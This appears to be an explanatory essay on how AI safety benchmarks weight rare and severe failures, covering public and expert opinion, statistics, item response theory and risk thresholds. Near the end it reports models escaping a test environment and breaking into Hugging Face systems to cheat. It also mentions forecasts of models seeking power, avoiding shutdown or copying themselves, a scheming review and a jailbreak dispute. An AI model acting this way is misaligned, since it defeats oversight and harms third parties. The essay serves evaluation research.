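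Experts' opinions varied widely across scenarios, while the public rated nearly all of them close to a general level of concern, according to PsyPost's *experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*. Weights based on such public ratings would be nearly equal and would barely change an unweighted score.

In a Pew Research Center survey, both Americans and AI experts were highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information, but 56% of the public and only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about job losses. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes the experts as people based in the US who had published on AI. They may know more about what AI can do, but they also had more to gain, since 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

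Advice to consult experts is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which ones, because their answers differ. The AI researchers Pew surveyed were less worried than the public, while the safety expert in the DICES study was stricter than the crowd. The Delphi panel, which came mostly from Europe and North America, gave high probabilities of catastrophe. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries that most are not. But the survey asked what worried them most, and someone who answers "misinformation" may still be worried about extinction.

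### Who could decide

AI developers have the best data on how their models fail, and they can change a priority within days. But they pay for the fixes and lose sales if a product looks dangerous, so they have a reason to give expensive problems a low weight. Their staff may also share blind spots. Moez Draief, defending open-source AI in evidence published by the UK Parliament, warned that relying on "a few engineers in a certain part of the world" to define safety would make problems harder to find.

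Independent evaluators have less to gain from a flattering score, and they can publish scores under several sets of weights. Competing benchmarks can reflect different values, and readers can choose among them. But nobody chose the evaluators to speak for the public, and a popular leaderboard can turn one small team's preferences into targets for the whole industry.

The people a failure would hurt often know things about it that others miss, and many would argue that they have the strongest right to be heard. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI's risks are particularly acute for groups that are already minoritised, and gave the example of systems that profile prisoners. But a group rarely has one opinion. In the study of AI-generated images, agreement among Black raters was only 1.12 times as high as their agreement with everyone else, and for women the ratio was 1.04. A few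 representatives could therefore misrepresent the rest. People also can't learn how often a model causes a harm just from living with it.

Regulators can combine specialist knowledge with public consultation and force companies to act, but each usually covers only part of the problem. The Joint Committee found that many UK regulators deal with some AI harms but that no single body coordinates them. The UK's AI Security Institute has the technical skill to test advanced models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

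Legislatures have the best claim to settle questions of value, because voters can remove their members. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, takes this position in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs write that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers and industry. The first of the ten gaps they list in the UK's framework for AI safety is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

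There are good reasons to doubt that a legislature could do this well. Politicians respond to voters' current worries, so their weights might follow salience as closely as pageviews do. Laws also change slowly, and the MPs themselves say regulation must become more flexible to keep up. Most developers of the most advanced models are in the United States or China, beyond the reach of UK law. A parliament also would not debate separate weights for each of the 15,000 questions in *UtilityBench*.

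But a parliament could reasonably vote on a few thresholds, like Lonkar's limits on critical errors, and leave the detailed weights to others. Specialists could estimate how often each failure causes harm, and a panel of ordinary people, with extra places for those most at risk, could judge how the harms compare. Evaluators could then publish both groups' answers, so that readers could see whether a low weight came from someone like Ben or someone like Chloe.

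This division of labour would still depend on evidence that companies control. The next two gaps the committee identifies are a lack of legal powers to access models and of independent checks on developers' safety claims. Until those gaps are closed, a company could accept a weight of 24 for its most dangerous failures while no one outside the company counts how often they occur.

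## How weighting treats rare and severe failures

A test can easily be too small to contain any of the most dangerous failures, so even an accurate count of them may be zero. Multiplying that count by a weight of 24 still gives zero. A count of zero is more reassuring when it comes from more tests.

### What a clean test can rule out

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the model passes all n tests, statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound on its failure rate.

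| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that passes 1,000 tests may never fail in use, but the tests can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3 million failures daily.

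The formula also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Another assumption is that the tests are independent, but a thousand rewordings of one prompt may provide little more evidence than a single test.

OpenAI's simulated deployments use far larger samples than most benchmarks, but they can still miss rare failures. Before checking the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or higher, which they treated as the lowest rate they could detect. A failure just below that rate would still occur almost 300 times in 10 million replies. The team says traditional stress tests remain crucial for such cases.

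Stress tests help because evaluators can deliberately create situations they know are dangerous. If one request in a million seeks help with a pathogen, a random sample of 1,000 requests will almost certainly contain none. But if the evaluator writes 1,000 pathogen requests and the model refuses them all, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% of such requests, or three failures per billion requests overall. That is at most 0.03 expected failures in 10 million uses, compared with 30,000 if the 1,000 requests had been a random sample with no failures. The calculation holds only if the written requests resemble real ones, and a determined attacker may try thousands of wordings. The test also depends on the evaluator having thought of pathogens.

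### Weights that vanish and weights that nobody can check

A weight based on frequency alone shrinks as the event becomes rarer, however severe the event is. This is why self-harm got less than a hundredth of the weight of sexual content in the WildChat example.

In a more extreme hypothetical case, one request in 100 leads to a mild failure that does 1 unit of harm, and one in 10 million leads to a disaster that does 100 million units. Weighted by frequency, the mild failure counts 100,000 times as much as the disaster. If the disaster were a thousand times worse, the ratio would stay the same, because the weight doesn't include severity.

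Weights based on attention also usually give rare failures little weight, since a failure that hardly ever happens produces few news reports and searches. But films and books have made an AI takeover famous even though one has never happened, so it could get a large weight while an obscure hazard of equal severity gets almost none.

Expected harm doesn't have to vanish, because a large severity can make up for a small probability. In the example, the disaster contributes 10 units of expected harm per request and the mild failure contributes 0.01. But that result depends on the figure of one in 10 million, which may be a guess:

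| Guessed probability of the disaster | Expected harm per request | Compared with the mild failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 1,000 times as much |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01 | Equal |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.00001 | A thousandth as much |

A model with any of these probabilities would almost certainly pass 100,000 random tests, so the tests can't show whether the disaster should get a thousand times the weight of the mild failure or a thousandth of it.

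### Tests chosen because models disagree

A severe failure can also drop out before anyone applies a weight. Full safety benchmarks are expensive to run, so researchers look for the few items that best tell models apart. They often use item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for human exams. Its usual form gives the probability that a model passes an item as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

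Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information that the item provides about a model's ability is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

In item response theory, an item that a model has an even chance of passing provides 0.25a² of information about the model's ability, where a measures how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. An item that the model has a 99% chance of passing provides about 0.01a², roughly 25 times less. An item that every model passes doesn't help to rank them, even if it is a request for help making a nerve agent.

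Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied these methods to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers removed items with no usable answers and items on which all models got the same result, reducing the total from 5,255 to 5,067. This means that all models got the same result on at most 3.6% of the items.

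The loss is small, but the rule removes items that every model fails as well as items that every model passes. If all 192 models gave a dangerous answer to the same question, that might be the most urgent finding in the set, but the question would not affect the ranking.

Shortening the tests removes far more items. The team built three tests of 25 items each, which together use less than 2% of the items. They also showed that about ten items, chosen one at a time to suit each model, can closely reproduce the ranking from all 296 HarmBench items. If a new model gave a dangerous answer to an item that nearly all earlier models had passed, the ten-item test would probably miss it, because it skips items whose results are nearly certain and therefore provide little information. The full benchmark would record the dangerous answer, although it would lower the model's score by only a third of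 a percentage point.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) ranked models on AIR-Bench 2024 using only six of its 5,694 items per model. The result had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from the full benchmark. But AIR-Bench has 314 risk categories, and six items can cover at most six of them, so at least 308 go untested for any given model. The team also converted AIR-Bench's severity grades into "safe" and "unsafe", and acknowledges that this loses information about severity.

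The item selection may be unstable, because there are far fewer AI models than human exam candidates. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that data from AI benchmarks often differ from those from human test-takers. Fonseca Rivera's team split its models in half and picked the 25 AdvBench items that best separated the models in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their power to separate models, or 68% after a statistical correction.

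Despite these limits, both teams largely achieved their goal of reproducing an existing score with a shorter test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues state that a short test doesn't show whether the full benchmark predicts safety in deployment, or whether the same items will be informative for future models.

These methods can also help detect odd failures, because a model that fails easy items while passing hard ones produces an improbable pattern of answers. The team used this to look for models that it had instructed to be extra cautious on only some test items. The check flagged at least 80% of those runs and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. But a single surprising failure probably wouldn't be enough to get a model flagged. A simple remedy is to use the short test for ranking and still give every model all of the most severe items.

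### A limit instead of a sum

In a weighted sum, good results elsewhere can offset a severe failure. AI developers avoid this for the worst hazards by setting separate thresholds, much as Lonkar proposed for critical errors in financial documents. Such thresholds appear in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, discusses frameworks that companies use to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Crossing a threshold requires a response, such as pausing a release or tightening security. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would cross such a threshold even if it rarely invented citations.

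These thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, not how often it fails. That avoids part of the sampling problem, because testers can give the model the dangerous task directly, and one clear success may be enough to justify action.

Jackson and colleagues object that risk depends not only on a model's capabilities but also on who uses it, what they want and how well their targets can defend themselves. Many thresholds are also vague. "Meaningful uplift" for someone making a biological weapon identifies the right concern but leaves unclear how much help is too much, so two companies could get the same test result and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

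California's SB 53 requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Equating the two thresholds implies a value of $20 million per death, 200 times the figure implied by the Delphi study's definition of catastrophe. A sharp threshold also treats similar harms very differently, since an event that killed 49 people would fall below it. If regulators judge events one at a time, a fault that killed 1,000 people in 1,000 separate incidents would never reach the threshold. A weighted sum handles that case better because it adds the deaths together.

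A dispute in June 2026 shows how much a single severe concern can count when it isn't averaged with anything else. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) describes how the US government used export controls against Anthropic shortly after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials cited a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could let users get help with hacking. Anthropic disputed the danger but suspended access, and the government later lifted the restrictions. Officials had given no clear standard of evidence. A threshold can protect the public from a failure that an average would hide, but if nobody defines it beforehand, the company can't know how to meet it and outsiders can't tell whether officials applied it fairly.

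### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures from small tests. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so it might refuse a query in the test but give dangerous instructions once in 10,000 tries. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. An evaluator learns more from measuring it than from a single pass or fail.

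The team measures the elicitation probability of every query in a small test and takes the ten highest. It then fits a line to them on a suitable scale and extends the line to larger numbers of queries. On that line, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. With made-up figures, the trend could look like this:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
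|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

Written as powers of ten, the probabilities have exponents of −8, −4, −2 and −1, each half the one before. An evaluator who tried the first 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failures. But if the trend holds, the worst of 100,000 queries will produce a failure one time in ten.

The team tested the method on queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous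 than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

They also forecast whether models would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere. Their predictions of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, but the models were answering multiple-choice questions and may behave differently when they can actually take the action.

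The largest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase, and the trend may not continue that far. The method also assumes that real queries resemble the test queries, but attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. Most of the chemical and biological forecasts predicted the chance of one specific harmful sentence, although many other answers could be just as useful to an attacker.

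In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. They generate prompts, keep the ones that lead to the most extreme replies, generate similar prompts and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each of four stages, the behaviour has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. This method takes far fewer tests than waiting for the behaviour to turn up by chance, and the team reports results from as few as 200.

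Eshra and colleagues have so far used the method on replies that run on far too long or repeat themselves, which waste computing power but rarely hurt anyone. The method needs a score that rises gradually as prompts get closer to producing the extreme behaviour, and such a score may be hard to devise for replies that help with a weapon. The prompts also come from a mathematical procedure instead of real users, and the researchers warn that the probabilities aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

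### Modelling the path to harm

Quantitative risk models are meant to estimate both how often an AI model will fail and how much harm will follow, since a forecast of frequency alone leaves out the harm. In one approach that Jackson and colleagues review, analysts break an attack into steps. They estimate how many people attempt it each year, how likely an attacker is to complete every step, and how much damage a successful attack does. They then estimate how AI changes each figure.

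Suppose 1,000 attackers a year attempt a five-step attack and have a 50% chance of succeeding at each step. If the steps are independent, about 31 of them (3.1%) will complete the attack. If AI raises the success rate at each step to 60%, about 78 will, which multiplies the damage by 2.5. If an expert guesses 60% when the true rate is 50%, the estimated damage will be too high by the same factor.

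The assumption that the steps are independent can matter even more. If half the attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is still 50%. But about 295 attacks succeed, over nine times as many as before, because the skilled attackers tend to pass every step.

Jackson's team expects AI abilities to be linked in a similar way, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Most current risk models still treat the steps as independent. Modelling the links would require many more estimates, because five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45.

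The results are also hard to check because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare them with, whereas an insurer can compare a flood model with past floods. Many risk models cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so the workshop suggested treating their results as lower bounds. A high result can then justify adding a safeguard, but a system with a low result may still be unsafe because of harms the model left out.

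Risk models can still help set priorities. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage even though the same safeguard reduces it most in both. Jackson's team thinks this agreement may matter more for decisions than an accurate total. A benchmark builder could likewise use several risk models to rank failures, then check whether the evaluation's conclusions hold for all weights consistent with that ranking.

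### When one guess decides everything

A well-known weakness of multiplying probability by severity is that a large enough harm can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. Suppose wrong drug doses from chatbots kill 500 people a year, and an evaluator guesses that AI has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 800 expected deaths a year, so extinction gets more weight than dosing errors. If a colleague guesses 1 in a billion instead, the expected deaths fall to 8, and dosing errors get about 60 times as much weight as extinction.

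No benchmark could show which guess is closer to the truth. An evaluator who also counted the people who would never be born could rank extinction first at almost any probability. Critics reasonably worry that this method lets whoever imagines the largest disaster set everyone else's priorities.

But leaving the hazard out is also a guess, because it has the same effect on the score as setting the hazard's probability to zero, and zero is usually harder to defend than a small number.

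A better reply is to require evaluators to explain how the harm would happen. If they set out the steps from a model's failure to the disaster, critics can challenge each step and may be able to test some of them, which they can't do with a bare guess of 1 in 10 million.

Evaluators can also decide separately whether to investigate a hazard and whether to act on it. A hazard that is too speculative to justify withholding a useful product may still be worth a few weeks of testing. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay about how the public should assess risk, responds to critics who want to focus on immediate harms instead of existential risk. Its title suggests the principle that the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention.

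Evaluators could also cap the weight of any hazard whose probability is a guess, perhaps at a quarter of the total weight. The cap would be arbitrary, but readers could see it and recalculate the score without it.

The objection also doesn't apply to every catastrophe. For most of the AI risks it rated, the Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more, though forecasters using a stricter definition gave much lower figures. If the panel is even roughly right, an evaluator can give these risks a large weight without relying on tiny probabilities or astronomical death tolls.

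### Where the testing effort goes

Counting benchmarks gives a partial check on the charge that safety testing favours popular harms. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks by how well people had identified and understood the risks involved:

| Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and defined in advance | Fixed jailbreak prompts | 170 |
| Expected but not fully understood | Automated searches for new jailbreaks | 33 |
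| Documented in other research but rarely tested as a safety problem | Worse performance on unfamiliar data | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Groups of AI agents copying one another | 2 |

The 170 benchmarks focus heavily on known risks, but a known risk can still be rare or severe. A set of questions about chemical weapons, for example, would also belong in the first row. The count therefore supports a narrower criticism, that benchmarks mostly test for failures somebody has already described.

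The two exceptions, one that used a language model to write new tests and one that let several AI agents interact, suggest how to look for others. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they don't cover, so a reader could easily take a good score on one of the other 138 as evidence of safety in general.

The content of benchmark questions supports the original charge more directly. Prandi and colleagues matched the questions in six well-known benchmarks to the four main risks in the EU's code of practice. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2% of the questions, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for 1.7%, offensive hacking for 0.8%, and loss of control for 0.4%.

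The figure for manipulation is misleadingly high, because nearly all of those questions test for made-up facts or discriminatory bias, and a model can get a fact wrong without manipulating anyone. The figure for weapons may also be too high, since only 17 of the 3,396 questions directly test knowledge of them. The EU code doesn't say which model behaviours belong to which risk, so Prandi's team had to decide for itself.

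*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a disagreement during the code's drafting about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal attention to others, such as threats to fundamental rights. The final text recognizes risks to fundamental rights but names only four specific risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of them, although more than 56,000 of the benchmark questions concern it.

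Counting questions also understates the work on severe risks, because one elaborate test can take more effort than thousands of multiple-choice questions. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the models try to attack. In July 2026 SaferAI, a non-profit based in Paris, published lessons from an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to work secretly against its developers. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks and a programme for reporting them. This work adds few or no questions to public benchmarks.

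The direction of the bias therefore depends on the kind of evaluation:

| Kind of evaluation | Gives most attention to | Most likely to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Public sets of questions | Failures that are already known and easy to grade | Unforeseen failures |
| Scores weighted by use or attention | Common or famous problems | Rare problems that few people discuss |
| Simulated deployment | Failures in ordinary conversations | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |
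| Short tests chosen by statistics | Items on which current models differ | Failures that all models share, or that only a new model has |
| Tests for frontier safety frameworks | Weapons, hacking and loss of control | Harms that are small in each case but widespread |

### The opposite charge

Domino and Weedon think public discussion has the opposite bias. In September 2026, after leaders of AI companies had warned about runaway systems and human extinction, the two wrote that imagined catastrophes were dominating the debate. They want the debate to focus more on what AI is already doing to people and their rights.

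They put much of the blame on how institutions define risk. Companies and academics choose the categories and often describe risk as a property of the model. This makes a technical safeguard the natural response, with AI developers and the experts who test their models in charge of it. It also makes it a secondary question who should be accountable to an injured person and what remedy that person should get.

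One of their main examples is an incident OpenAI disclosed in summer 2026. During an evaluation, its models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information that would help them cheat. News reports described a "rogue" agent. Independent investigators identified several human decisions that had contributed to the incident, but treated governance as outside their scope.

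Domino and Weedon are right that a story about a rogue agent can hide the people who set up the test. But the break-in happened, so it is a poor example of an imagined catastrophe and a good reason to test whether models can escape human control. Their essay discusses public debate and doesn't compare numbers of tests or budgets to show where testing effort goes. Its complaint fits the EU's list of specific risks much better than it fits the benchmarks that Prandi's team examined, which have tens of thousands of questions about bias.

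Experiments can test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, which is part of the complaint. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how large the impact would be.

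In the first experiment, the items about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the belief that AI could cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave some support to the distraction theory. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

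Hoes and Gilardi find no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones but rated the impact of both about equally. An evaluator who used those impact ratings as severity weights would treat human extinction as about as bad as problems such as bias or misinformation.

The experiments measured people's opinions after they had read a few headlines, not how companies or governments divide their budgets. People can worry about two dangers at once, but an evaluation team has limited working hours. If ten evaluators move from testing for bias to testing for biological weapons, they stop testing for bias even if they care about it as much as before.
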